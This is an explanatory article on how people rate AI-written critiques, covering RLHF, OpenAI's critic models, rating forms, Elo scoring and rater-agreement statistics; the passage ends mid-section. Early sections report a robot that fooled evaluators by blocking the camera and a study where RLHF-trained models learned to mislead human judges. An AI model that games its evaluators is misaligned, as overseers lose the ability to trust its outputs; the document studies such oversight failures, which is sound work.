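# Human helpfulness ratings of model-written critiques and their biases

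## What is a model-written critique, and why do people rate it?

A model-written critique is a text in which a language model points out one or more flaws in a piece of work. The work can be an answer to a question, a summary, a computer program or a research paper. The model that writes the critique, called the critic, may be an ordinary chatbot with a suitable prompt or a model trained for the job. Some critiques are a single sentence. One from 2022 points out that a summary that places a story in a medieval kingdom should have mentioned that the setting is a video game. Others are lists of comments, each attached to a line of code.

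The people who rate these critiques may be paid contractors, subject experts or the people who wrote the reviewed work. They are usually asked for a helpfulness rating, which is one overall judgement of how useful the critique is. The practice grew out of one method of training AI systems and a worry about its consequences.

### Learning from human judgement

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip without anyone writing down what a backflip is. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip, about 900 times in less than an hour. The software found a scoring rule that explained those choices, and the robot practised until it scored well.

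Language model developers adopted the same idea, calling it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a model to imitate answers that people wrote. Next, they ask people to compare pairs of the model's answers, and they use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will like. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its answers earn high scores from the reward model. The method appeals to developers because judging an answer usually takes less time and skill than writing a good one.

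Such a model learns to produce whatever people approve of, but people approve of some things that are wrong. For example, in the 2017 project, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the evaluators into thinking it was grasping the object. The researchers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene to make depth easier to see. It is much less obvious how to make errors in a long computer program easier to see.

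This effect has been measured in language models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's answers before and after it was trained this way, allowing three minutes for a question about a long passage and ten for a program. Across three set-ups, approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. In one of the reading set-ups, people accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. The models were small even for their day and the time limits were tight, so the direction of these changes matters more than their exact size.

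More recent evidence suggests that models now outperform people on some fairly ordinary tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave more than 420 people recruited online questions on knowledge, long documents and the detection of deception. By majority vote, the people got 49.9% right, while GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, got 68.9%. On the questions where the model's confidence was lowest, showing people its two likeliest answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain came mainly from questions the model got right, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. Where the model was wrong, it rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. This shows that AI help can make people more accurate without making them much better at catching the AI's mistakes. The study bears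 on critics only indirectly, because the participants were not specialists and saw suggested answers rather than critiques.

### Two critics from OpenAI

One proposed remedy is a critic, a model that points out flaws people might not find by themselves, so that they can check each one. Researchers treat this as part of "scalable oversight", the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work is hard for people to evaluate. The proposal rests on the assumption that judging a critique is easier than judging the work itself. For example, someone who would have missed a bug in a program may well recognise it once a comment points to the line.

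In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this on summaries, each covering one aspect of a short story, a Wikipedia article or a web page. The OpenAI team collected critiques written by people and trained a model to imitate them. The team then asked labellers (OpenAI's word for people who write and judge its data) to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model.

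The labellers with help listed about 50% more flaws. They might have done so by accepting bad suggestions, so the team added a check. For some summaries, the writer had hidden a flaw and recorded it. Labellers working alone found this flaw 27% of the time, and labellers with the critic found it 45% of the time. The writers also judged whether the other complaints about their summaries were valid, and accepted 71% of those made with help and 73% of those made without it. The extra complaints were therefore about as sound as the rest, though the largest increase was in minor ones.

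Raters found human-written critiques helpful substantially more often than those written by the 2022 critic model. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) also concedes that the task was easy. People need only about ten minutes to evaluate such a summary, which makes it a weak stand-in for work that they cannot check.

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) presented CriticGPT, a model of the GPT-4 family from the same company that critiques code written by ChatGPT. Unlike the 2022 model, which imitated human examples, CriticGPT learned from human ratings. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, recorded what they had changed, and then rated several critiques of the altered program. The team trained a reward model on these ratings and trained the critic to score well with it.

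In the best-known result, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques of code with naturally occurring errors to critiques by other contractors in about 63% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) also reports a preference of about 63% for CriticGPT over plain ChatGPT (the two figures are 62.8% and 62.7%). On code with planted bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, and CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs than people did. The human reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each critique.

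But CriticGPT also raised far more nitpicks (true complaints too minor to be worth raising) than the human reviewers did, and it reported more flaws that did not exist. Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors alone and made fewer false complaints than CriticGPT alone. In a separate experiment, critiques from an early version of CriticGPT did not significantly help contractors judge which of two solutions to a hard programming problem worked.

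Much stronger models exist now, so these figures don't measure what a critic can do in 2026. The method of judging critics by asking people is still in use.

### What the ratings are used for

The most visible use of these ratings is to compare critics. The 63% figure summarizes ratings in this way, with the critique that had the higher overall rating winning each comparison. Ratings also serve as training data, as they did for CriticGPT.

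Ratings also help determine which critiques people see. The 2022 model was also trained on people's yes-or-no verdicts on whether a critique was valid and helpful, and it could predict that verdict for a new critique. Saunders and colleagues sorted the critiques by this prediction before showing them to the labellers. The 2024 team used a search procedure that produced 28 candidate critiques for each program and kept one, based on the reward model's score plus an adjustment for the number of comments.

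Ratings also inform the decision whether to deploy a critic. In June 2024 OpenAI announced that it was starting to use models like CriticGPT in its own data labelling. In December 2025, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) described CriticGPT as designed for simpler tasks and unsuited to practical deployment. The team's successor to CriticGPT reviews proposed changes to whole code bases. To tune it, the team had experienced engineers mark which comments were incorrect and which were important, and accepted that the reviewer would miss somewhat more bugs in return for fewer false alarms. Once the reviewer was in use, over 80% of developers' reactions to its comments were positive, and developers changed their code after 52.7% of comments.

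Rater bias can therefore do harm at several points. If raters favor a certain kind of critique, a critic that writes that kind will win comparisons, later critics will learn to write it, and a filter built on ratings will rank it highest.

### Helpful, correct and severe

A helpfulness rating is a rater's overall verdict on a critique. It combines correctness (whether the flaw the critique describes is really there), severity (how much the flaw matters if it is real), and other qualities such as clarity, brevity and style. A critique can be strong in some of these and weak in others, so a high helpfulness rating does not guarantee that the critique is correct.

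McAleese and colleagues illustrate the difficulty by asking which of two critiques of the same faulty program is better. One correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim. The other makes no errors but raises only two minor quibbles and misses the serious bug.

The answer depends on what mistakes cost. Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for the value of showing a developer a single finding:

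$$pS - V - (1 - p)F$$

Here *p* is the chance that the finding is correct, *S* is what a correct finding would save, *V* is the effort of checking it, and *F* is the damage a false alarm does. The finding's value is *pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F*. To apply this to the dilemma with invented numbers, suppose that fixing the serious bug saves ten hours, checking any comment takes half an hour, and a false claim wastes another two hours. The true comment in the first critique is then worth 9.5 hours and the false one loses 2.5, for a total of 7. If each quibble saves six minutes, the second critique is worth minus 0.8 hours, because checking each quibble takes longer than the time it saves.

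If the developer is instead inexperienced, believes the false claim and spends twelve hours rewriting code that worked, the value of the first critique falls to minus 3 hours. The second critique is now better, although the text of both is unchanged.

A single overall score hides all of this. Say that a rater gives the first critique five points out of seven and the second three. The rater may have noticed the false claim and reasonably decided that the serious bug outweighed it, or may never have noticed that the claim was false. The scores are the same in both cases, but they reflect a correct understanding of the critique only in the first. A reward model trained on such scores can't distinguish the two cases either. For this reason, the 2024 team also asked its contractors separate questions about missed problems, nitpicks and false complaints.

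A single CriticGPT critique can contain both a valid finding and exaggerated warnings. In one sample, a program is supposed to open files only from a folder named "/safedir", and it checks whether the file's path begins with that text. CriticGPT correctly pointed out that a user could get around the check with a similarly named folder. It also warned that opening the file in read-only mode might create vulnerabilities, though this is a minor concern. The paper acknowledges that CriticGPT overstated the severity of other issues in that program.

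Raters can judge a critique correct and still give it a low overall score, as later work on critiques of arguments shows. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains 951 critiques, about half of them model-written, each scored from 0 to 1 for overall quality and for several specific qualities, including correctness. One critique responds to an argument for approval voting, a system in which people vote for every candidate they approve of. It objects that voters would still have to think strategically. Four raters scored its correctness between 0.96 and 1.00 and its overall quality between 0.27 and 0.35. The objection is true, but it addresses only one of several advantages claimed for the system.

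Another critique in the collection has the opposite profile. The argument under review is meant to derive a moral conclusion from two facts: that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. According to the critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". This objection is central to the argument and sounds right. Three raters gave it 1.00 for centrality but no more than 0.20 for correctness, and they gave nearly full marks to a rival critique that located the hidden "ought" in the second premise. Claude Opus 4, a strong model at the time, mistakenly gave the incorrect critique 0.9 overall.

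Those raters knew the subject and typically spent five to fifteen minutes on even a short example. Under ordinary conditions, correctness can be hard to judge. Trębacz said in a talk with the same title as the post, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, that even very experienced engineers struggled to tell whether a comment on someone else's code was correct. More than once, she thought a comment on her own code was wrong and learned that it was right only after investigating for an hour. A rater with only ten minutes would presumably have marked those comments as mistakes.

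The use of critics assumes that checking a complaint is easier than finding the flaw, which is true for some complaints but not others. When it isn't true, a rater has to go by something else, and a critique's length, confident tone and number of complaints are easy to see. The main question about helpfulness ratings is whether a higher rating means a more accurate critique in these cases.

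## What do raters score, and how do their answers become a result?

Researchers who collect helpfulness ratings have to decide whether raters will judge a whole critique or a single complaint within one. They also have to choose what raters will judge it against, such as a fixed scale, other critiques of the same work, or a flaw known in advance. Then they need a way to combine thousands of answers into one or two numbers. These choices can change which critic scores best, even when the critiques and the raters stay the same.

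### Yes or no

Saunders and colleagues used the simplest form of rating, a single yes-or-no judgment. A labeller read a text, several questions about it and one model-written answer to each question. Each answer came with 8 to 16 critiques from the critic model, and the labeller judged whether each critique was valid and helpful. The labellers made nearly 47,000 of these judgments.

The project told critique writers to make one point at a time, and the model learned from their examples, so a rater's yes or no usually applied to a single complaint. A yes means the complaint is true and useful, but a no is harder to interpret because the complaint could be false, or true but not useful.

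The critic also had to produce a critique even when the summary was perfect. A low share of helpful critiques could therefore mean a weak critic or good summaries. To separate the two, the team asked labellers who had found no helpful critique whether one was possible. The team compared the model with human critics only on answers in which people had found a flaw.

A critic could still get many critiques rated helpful by raising trivial points, so the team sometimes asked labellers to mark which critiques were "clearly helpful", meaning unambiguously helpful and not just nitpicks.

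Labellers rated severity on four levels: minor, medium, major and critical. The team intended each level to be about twice as severe as the one below, so a critical flaw would be about as severe as eight minor ones. Labellers also assigned each critique a category: coverage (the summary leaves out something relevant), accuracy (it contains wrong information), coherence (it is confusing or badly written) or other. They gave both labels to critiques they wrote themselves and, in some rounds, to model-written critiques they had marked as helpful. Nobody recorded how severe a rejected critique would have been if it had been true.

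### Four critiques side by side

For CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues designed a longer form. A contractor saw four critiques of the same program at once, without knowing who or what had written each. The contractor also saw a description of a reference flaw, a bug that someone had planted or noticed earlier. The contractor then answered six questions about each critique on a scale from 1 to 7.

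| Question | 1 means | 7 means |
|---|---|---|
| Did the critique point out the reference flaw? | definitely missed | definitely included |
| Did it miss any clear and severe problems? | missing problems | all problems mentioned |
| Does it contain at least one nitpick? | no | yes |
| Does it contain at least one "fake problem"? | no | yes |
| How concise is it? | very wordy | very concise |
| How good is it relative to the others? | the worst critique | the best critique |

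A "fake problem" is a false complaint, which the paper also calls a hallucinated bug. Contractors also wrote a short rationale for their ratings, and more experienced contractors checked some of each person's tasks (a median of 14%).

On the first five questions, a 4 means "I'm unsure". For the questions about nitpicks and false complaints, the scale therefore measures how certain the rater is that there is at least one, not how many there are. A critique with one obvious nitpick and a critique with nine should both get a 7.

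The answer to the last question is the helpfulness rating. The instructions told contractors to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive, concise and free of nitpicks. The form doesn't specify how to weigh these goals against each other, so each contractor has to decide how many nitpicks would outweigh catching a serious bug.

This question also scores each critique only relative to the other three, so a mediocre critique can get a 7 if the others are worse. The team compared critiques this way because people's ratings are more consistent within a comparison than across separate ones. If one contractor is stricter than another, the strictness affects all four critiques equally and doesn't change how they compare.

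The overall ranking shows which critique won, but not whether it was any good. The other questions can lose the same information if researchers look only at which critique scored higher. In the paper's example, one critique scores 1 for comprehensiveness and another scores 2. The second counts as more comprehensive, although both scores mean that the critique probably missed something severe. The team also reported what share of critiques were comprehensive, which preserves the absolute level for that question, but the overall ranking has no equivalent measure.

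### From rankings to Elo points

Four critiques make six pairs. In each pair, the critique with the higher overall score wins, and a tie counts as half a win for each side. Suppose a contractor gives scores of 7, 5, 5 and 2. The first critique beats the other three, the middle two tie, and both beat the last. Scores of 7, 6, 6 and 5 would produce the same six results, so this method discards the size of the gaps between scores.

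The team summarised the results as Elo scores, a system best known for ranking chess players. Each critic gets a number *R*, and the difference between two critics' numbers gives the probability that a rater prefers one to the other:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

If the two numbers are equal, the probability is one half. If A is 400 points ahead, the probability is 10/11, or about 91%. The team found the set of numbers that best fitted all the comparisons.

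For a single pair of critics, the formula also works in reverse. If raters prefer A with probability *p*, the difference in points is:

$$R_A - R_B = 400 \log_{10} \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques over human ones 62.8% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. Dividing 0.628 by 0.372 gives 1.688, whose base-10 logarithm is 0.227. Multiplying by 400 gives a lead of about 91 points. The paper's 69% confidence interval runs from 60.5% to 65.1%, or from 74 to 108 points. The more common 95% interval would be about twice as wide.

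The preference of more than 80% on code with planted bugs corresponds to a lead of over 240 Elo points. The planted bugs were harder for people to find and more severe on average. An Elo lead depends on the material as well as on the critics, so 91 points is not a fixed measure of CriticGPT's advantage over people.

Elo scores also have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every critic's score changes none of the predictions, and a group of useless critics could have the same spread of scores as a group of excellent ones.

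A single ranking can also hide differences between critics that appear in the answers to the other questions. When contractors wrote critiques with CriticGPT's help, raters preferred the results to critiques by contractors alone 60.4% of the time, a lead of 73 points. CriticGPT's own lead was slightly larger, at 91 points, though the margins of error overlap. By this measure, adding a person to CriticGPT brought no clear improvement. But answers to the separate questions show that contractors working with CriticGPT made fewer false complaints, as already described, and fewer nitpicks than CriticGPT alone.

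### One complaint, three questions

A rating of a whole critique can't show which of its complaints were good. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had people rate every complaint separately. Their study covers 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, each with up to three human reviews and up to three AI reviews. The researchers used cues such as bullet points and words like "First" and "Second" to split the human reviews into review items, each containing a single complaint about one aspect of the paper. The AI models wrote their reviews as separate items from the start. Forty-five scientists then rated 2,960 items, which took about three hours per paper.

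The form works as a cascade, in which a complaint has to pass one question to reach the next:

1. **Correctness.** Is the main point "correct and clearly stated"? Scientists had to choose "Not Correct" if they had any slight doubt, so this label covers true complaints that are badly worded as well as false ones.
2. **Severity**, which the study calls significance. A correct item is "Significant" if it is insightful and helps to improve the paper. It is "Marginally Significant" if it is worth keeping but doesn't directly help, like a note about a typo. It is "Not Significant" if the review would be better without it.
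3. **Evidence.** If the item is at least marginally significant, does it come with enough evidence or concrete reasoning?

An item is "fully positive" if it gets the best answer to all three questions. The researchers calculated the share of fully positive items in each review and averaged it across papers. GPT-5.2, the best of the three models, scored 60.0%. The top-rated human reviewers scored 48.2% and the lowest-rated ones 36.2%. (After rating the items, the scientists chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.)

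The counts behind these averages show where the items fell short. Items on papers with two raters count twice.

| | GPT-5.2 | Top-rated human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 442 | 1,139 |
| Correct | 384 | 1,066 |
| Correct and significant | 260 | 570 |
| Fully positive | 259 | 544 |

GPT-5.2's items failed the first question, on correctness, about twice as often as the human reviewers' items did (13% against 6%). GPT-5.2 still won because only 32% of its correct items were rated below "Significant", compared with 47% of the human reviewers' correct items. The evidence question eliminated just one of GPT-5.2's significant items, so it barely changed GPT-5.2's result.

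The composite therefore treats a false complaint and a note about a typo the same way, as not fully positive, although a false complaint can harm the paper's author far more.

The cascade also leaves no record of how serious a false complaint sounded. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a paper on air quality had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, which underestimate fine-particle pollution in places like China. A scientist replied that the paper describes such a correction in lines 489 to 496. The objection could have been important if the paper had ignored the problem, but under the form's rules it is "Not Correct" and gets no severity rating. The average severities that Kim and colleagues report, 1.61 out of 2 for GPT-5.2's items and 1.39 for those of the top-rated human reviewers, therefore cover only the correct items.

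A percentage is also a poor measure of how much a review covers. The models could list at most five items and were told to include only significant problems. Human reviews had no such limit and contained 8.8 items on average, compared with 4.2 for the models. The limit may well have helped the models, because a reviewer who leaves out typos gets a higher percentage, although Kim and colleagues call it a stricter bar for AI. In absolute numbers, the top-rated human reviewers received about twice as many fully positive ratings as GPT-5.2.

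This may be why the scientists' opinions of whole reviews were less favourable to the model. They judged that GPT-5.2 matched or exceeded the top-rated human reviewer in 48.6% of cases. Kim and colleagues see these judgements as support for the item ratings, and the order of the three models does roughly match their scores. But a reader who saw only the composite would expect GPT-5.2 to match or beat the best human reviewer in more than half of cases.

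The method of averaging can change the result. The lowest-rated human reviewers score 36.2% when every paper counts equally but 29.3% when every item counts equally, because papers with many items then carry more weight.

### Fixed levels, reference comments and arguments

In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) had 7,740 participants rate whole reviews written by people for NeurIPS 2022, a large machine learning conference. Each participant gave an overall score from 1 to 7. Unlike the CriticGPT form, theirs described each level. A 1 is for a very poor review, such as generic text that would fit any paper. A 4 is for an acceptable review in which nothing stands out, and a 7 is for an exceptional one, perhaps because it helps the authors improve the paper substantially.

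These descriptions give the scores an absolute meaning. The median was 4, so raters found the typical review acceptable but unremarkable. But some levels combine different problems. A review can get a 3 for having serious flaws in one respect, or for offering little insight even though it has no serious flaws.

Participants also rated, on a scale from −2 to 2, how far they agreed with four statements: that the review showed an adequate understanding of the paper, covered all the required aspects, supported its evaluations and gave constructive feedback. None of the statements is specifically about correctness, which is mentioned only in a note explaining what counts as a well-supported evaluation. A well-argued review with one false claim could therefore score highly on all four.

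Code review studies sometimes compare a model's comments with what a human reviewer wrote about the same change. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LAURA*, tested a method that gives language models extra context for reviewing code. Four experienced developers sorted the resulting reviews of 384 code changes into four categories:

- **Instrumental:** the review fully matches the human reviewer's comment and has no obvious errors.
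- **Helpful:** it matches in part, but may be incomplete or inaccurate.
- **Uncertain:** it makes different suggestions that contain no errors and don't conflict with the human comment.
- **Misleading:** it contradicts the human comment, is irrelevant or incomprehensible, or offers nothing meaningful.

In one case, a programmer had changed how a program builds a piece of text. The human reviewer warned that the text might be cut short and asked for tests. The developers rated one model's review "Instrumental" because it included both points. They rated a second "Helpful" because it included the warning but not the request for tests, and a third "Misleading" because it simply approved the change.

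The result is the share of reviews in each category. For the version based on ChatGPT-4o, 20.0% were instrumental, 22.2% were helpful and 0.8% were misleading. The remaining 57% were uncertain, a category that can include both real bugs the human reviewer overlooked and harmless but unnecessary suggestions. Zhang and colleagues chose this label because they couldn't know the requirements of all 1,807 software projects in their data, but it means a model gets no credit for noticing problems the human reviewer missed.

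In *iCodeReviewer* (2025), engineers applied the same four labels to comments about security flaws. Their ratings, unlike an automatic measure, showed that a prompt that improved the tool's score for detecting flaws also led to more misleading comments.

Philosophical arguments usually have no agreed flaw to use as a reference, so Cooper and colleagues use seven scales: overall quality, correctness, clarity, centrality (how important the attacked point is to the argument), strength (how successful the attack is), dead weight (how much of the text is beside the point) and whether the critique sticks to a single issue. Correctness is a matter of degree, so a critique that mixes true and false claims gets an intermediate score. Raters often disagreed only because they had estimated the proportion of each differently.

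Centrality and strength are difficult to separate. Two raters of the critique of approval voting mentioned earlier agreed on how much damage it did, but differed over whether it was a strong attack on a side issue or a weaker attack on a more important one. One gave it 0.34 for centrality and 0.94 for strength, while the other gave it 0.50 and 0.55. Their strength scores are far apart, but multiplying each rater's two scores gives 0.32 and 0.28, which are close to each other and to the overall scores of 0.35 and 0.27.

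For this reason, Cooper and colleagues use the product when they compare a model's ratings with a person's. In their formula, the difference in overall scores counts for half the total, the difference in the products for a fifth, and the difference in correctness for a tenth. If the person rated the critique's clarity below 0.5, only clarity and overall quality count, because someone who can't tell what a critique means can't reliably judge whether it is right.

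They also measure whether the model ranks critiques of the same argument in the same order as the person does. This measure is unaffected by how generous or strict the model is, but it has the same drawback as the CriticGPT rankings. A model could order every pair correctly and still give high marks to critiques that an expert considers poor.

### One critique on three forms

An invented example shows how much the form can matter. A program calculates the average value of a customer's orders, and a critique makes three complaints about it. The first, that the program crashes if the customer has no orders, is true and serious. The second, that it alters the original list of orders, is false, because it works on a copy. The third, that a variable should have a clearer name, is true but trivial. The raters recognise all of this, and the crash is the program's only serious bug.

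On the 2022 form, a labeller who judges the critique as a whole would probably say yes, because it contains a valid and helpful point. A labeller who judges each complaint separately would say yes to the first and no to the second, and could go either way on the third. Only the first would meet the stricter "clearly helpful" standard.

On the CriticGPT form, the critique gets a 7 for including the reference flaw and a 7 for mentioning all severe problems. It also gets a 7 for containing a nitpick and a 7 for containing a false complaint, and on these last two items a high score is bad. Its overall score depends on the other three critiques. It is likely to win every comparison if they all miss the crash, and to lose every comparison if they all report the crash and nothing else.

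On the form used by Kim and colleagues, the first complaint is correct, significant and, if the critique explains the crash, well supported. The second is incorrect, and the third is correct but not significant. Two of the three complaints (67%) are therefore correct, and one (33%) is fully positive. The correct complaints have an average severity of 1 out of 2.

Now suppose the critic adds five more nitpicks, all true. A labeller using the 2022 form might still say yes to the critique as a whole. On the CriticGPT form, the answer about nitpicks stays at 7, and only the marks for conciseness and overall quality can fall. On the form Kim and colleagues used, correctness rises to 88%, because seven of the eight complaints are now true, but the fully positive share drops to 13%.

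Making the false complaint more alarming has less effect. If the critique claimed that the program exposed customers' credit card numbers, the complaint would still get a no on the first form, a 7 for "fake problem" on the second and "Not Correct" on the third. Only an overall judgement could reflect the greater harm this claim might do, and only if the rater realised it was false.

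## How often do raters agree about a critique?

Unlike the invented raters in that example, real raters often notice different things. Researchers measure how often this happens by having two people rate the same critique separately. If the two disagree about whether a flaw exists, one of them must be wrong, but agreement doesn't prove that both are right, because they may have guessed alike or made the same mistake.

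### Three measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. It can be high by chance if both raters use one label most of the time. Suppose two people label complaints at random, each using "Correct" 89% of the time. They both say "Correct" on 79% of items (0.89 × 0.89) and "Not Correct" on another 1% (0.11 × 0.11), so they agree on 80%.

Chance-corrected measures subtract the agreement that luck would produce. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 share the same basic formula:

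$$\frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect by chance. The result is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts. The measures differ in how they calculate $p_e$:

$$\text{kappa: } p_e = \sum_k a_k b_k \qquad\qquad \text{AC1: } p_e = \frac{1}{q-1}\sum_k \pi_k(1-\pi_k)$$

In these formulas, $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the shares of items that the first and second raters put in category $k$, $\pi_k$ is the average of those two shares, and $q$ is the number of categories.

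Kappa calculates chance agreement as if both raters labelled at random in their usual proportions, like the pair above. AC1 assumes that raters guess only on items that are hard to classify, and that a lopsided mix of labels is a sign that few items are hard. When one label dominates, expected chance agreement goes up under kappa and down under AC1. When there are two labels and each rater uses each one half the time, expected chance agreement is one half under both formulas, so the measures give the same result.

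### 908 complaints with two ratings each

Kim and colleagues had a second scientist rate the review items for 27 of the 82 papers in their study. This produced two independent ratings for each of 908 items, 568 written by human reviewers and 340 by AI models. The scientists followed written guidelines but had no training session to align their standards.

| Question | Items | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
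|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Severity (three levels) | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Evidence | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The number of items falls from row to row because of the form's cascade.

On a common scale of verbal labels, agreement about correctness is "fair" according to kappa and "almost perfect" according to AC1, although both describe the same answers. The item counts help to explain this. Only items that both scientists marked as correct have two severity ratings, so there were 743 of those. Agreement of 85.8% means that the scientists gave the same answer on 779 items, which leaves 36 that both rejected. They split on the remaining 129. On average, then, each scientist marked about 89% of items as correct, the same share as the random labellers. Kappa comes out as:

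$$\frac{0.858 - (0.89^2 + 0.11^2)}{1 - (0.89^2 + 0.11^2)} = \frac{0.858 - 0.804}{1 - 0.804} \approx 0.28$$

With two categories, the chance term for AC1 simplifies to 2 × 0.89 × 0.11, or 0.196:

$$\frac{0.858 - 0.196}{1 - 0.196} \approx 0.82$$

Kim and colleagues use AC1 as their main measure because kappa can be very low when one answer dominates, even if raters rarely disagree. That worry is reasonable, but AC1 overstates agreement here. The random labellers, who label without reading the complaints, would get a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.76.

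The scientists' agreement on rejections is more telling. They gave 201 "Not Correct" verdicts, two for each of the 36 items both rejected and one for each of the 129 only one rejected. Only 72 of these verdicts, or 36%, matched the other scientist's. Random labelling would have produced 11%, so the agreement was clearly not just chance. But most of the scientists' overall agreement was on complaints they both accepted. The share of the 908 items counted as incorrect is 4% if both scientists must reject a complaint and 18% if one rejection is enough.

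The same calculation shows a difference between human and AI reviewers that is not visible in percent agreement. Agreement about correctness was 84.7% for human-written items and 87.6% for AI-written ones, and AC1 was also similar (0.81 and 0.84). But when one scientist rejected an AI-written item, the other also rejected it in 54% of cases, compared with 20% for human-written items. Kappa was correspondingly higher for AI-written items (0.47 versus 0.12). Perhaps the models' mistakes were easier to verify, for instance because the models had missed a passage that a scientist could look up. However, these differences rest on few cases, since both scientists rejected just 25 AI-written items and 11 human-written ones.

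The scientists disagreed far more about severity, and to about the same extent for human and AI items. Percent agreement slightly overstates this disagreement because it treats "Significant" against "Marginally Significant" the same as "Significant" against "Not Significant". The scientists gave the same answers about both correctness and severity for only about 481 of the 908 items, or 53%. GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated human reviewers comes mainly from severity, the question on which the scientists agreed least.

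### Which of two critiques is better?

Saunders and colleagues report that their raters agreed around 75% of the time when comparing two critiques. Choosing at random would produce 50% agreement. The raters agreed about as often when they compared the summaries themselves.

This is some evidence against the idea that a critique is easier to judge than the work it criticises. However, the labellers ranked only critiques they had already marked as helpful, which probably removed the easiest comparisons, those between a good critique and a useless one.

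McAleese and colleagues found that contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall. Contractors disagreed most when the critiques were of ordinary ChatGPT code that had received a low rating, because they had no description of a known bug. They agreed much more when the code had a planted bug and they had a description of it. They also agreed more about whether a critique had caught the reference flaw than about whether it was comprehensive, contained a nitpick or made a false complaint.

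A reference flaw gives raters something definite to look for, which probably explains much of the improvement. The planted bugs were also more severe on average than natural ones, so a critique that missed one may have been more obviously inadequate. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

Low agreement may also have affected training. McAleese and colleagues trained some critics only on comparisons of critiques of unaltered code, and these critics did much worse in automated tests. The team suspects that disagreement among the contractors produced a poorer reward model, though they didn't test this explanation separately.

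Goldberg and colleagues took pairs of human-written reviews that the same two people had scored, and checked whether both people put them in the same order. The raters disagreed in 28% to 32% of cases, depending on whether they were scoring overall quality or one of the four specific criteria. Reviewers disagree about papers at the same conference about as often. In an earlier experiment, co-authors who compared the contributions of papers they had written together disagreed 32% of the time.

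These figures leave out ties, which made up 29% of pairs for the overall score. McAleese and colleagues broke ties at random instead, which pulls agreement towards 50%. If Goldberg and colleagues had done the same, agreement of 70% would have fallen to about 64%:

$$0.71 \times 0.70 + 0.29 \times 0.50 \approx 0.64$$

A difference of several percentage points between two studies may therefore come from how they handle ties.

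### Quality, strictness and noise

Raters can disagree because one is stricter than the other, or because they react differently to a particular review. Goldberg and colleagues separated these causes with a simple model of the overall score:

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

The score $y_{ij}$ that rater $j$ gives to review $i$ is the sum of the review's quality $f_i$, the rater's offset $b_j$, and noise $\varepsilon_{ij}$. The offset is positive for a lenient rater and negative for a strict one. The noise is everything else that affects this rater's score for this review, such as a lapse of attention or a dislike of the review's style.

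The model estimates the variance of each part of a score. For external raters, who had relevant expertise but hadn't handled the paper, the variance of the strictness offsets was 0.441 times that of quality, and the variance of the noise was 1.467 times that of quality. On the seven-point scale, the standard deviation was about 0.76 points for quality, 0.51 for strictness and 0.92 for noise, so a single score depends more on noise than on the quality of the review.

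These figures make it possible to work out the reliability of a rating, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from quality. When *n* different people rate each review and the researchers average their scores, the errors partly cancel out:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{1}{1 + (0.441 + 1.467)/n}$$

| Raters per review | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.72 |
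| 10 | 0.84 |

Reaching a reliability of 0.90 would take 18 raters. The equivalent estimates for paper reviews at the 2014 conference imply a reliability of 0.45 for a single score. By this measure, people judged reviews less consistently than papers, although the two exercises used different scales.

Side-by-side comparison cancels out differences in how strict raters are, but in the model these differences account for less than a quarter of the error in these scores. Removing them would raise the reliability of a single rating from 0.34 to only 0.41. The gain would be larger if seeing the texts together also reduced the noise.

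As a check, the same estimates predict how often two raters will put a pair of reviews in the same order. If scores are normally distributed and ties can't occur, the probability is ½ + arcsin(0.405)/π, or about 63%. This is close to the 64% that results from breaking the ties at random, so the model is consistent with the direct count of disagreements.

### Same facts, different weights

Some of what the model treats as noise is a difference of opinion. Two raters can agree about everything a critique gets right and wrong and still give it different overall scores because they weigh those things differently.

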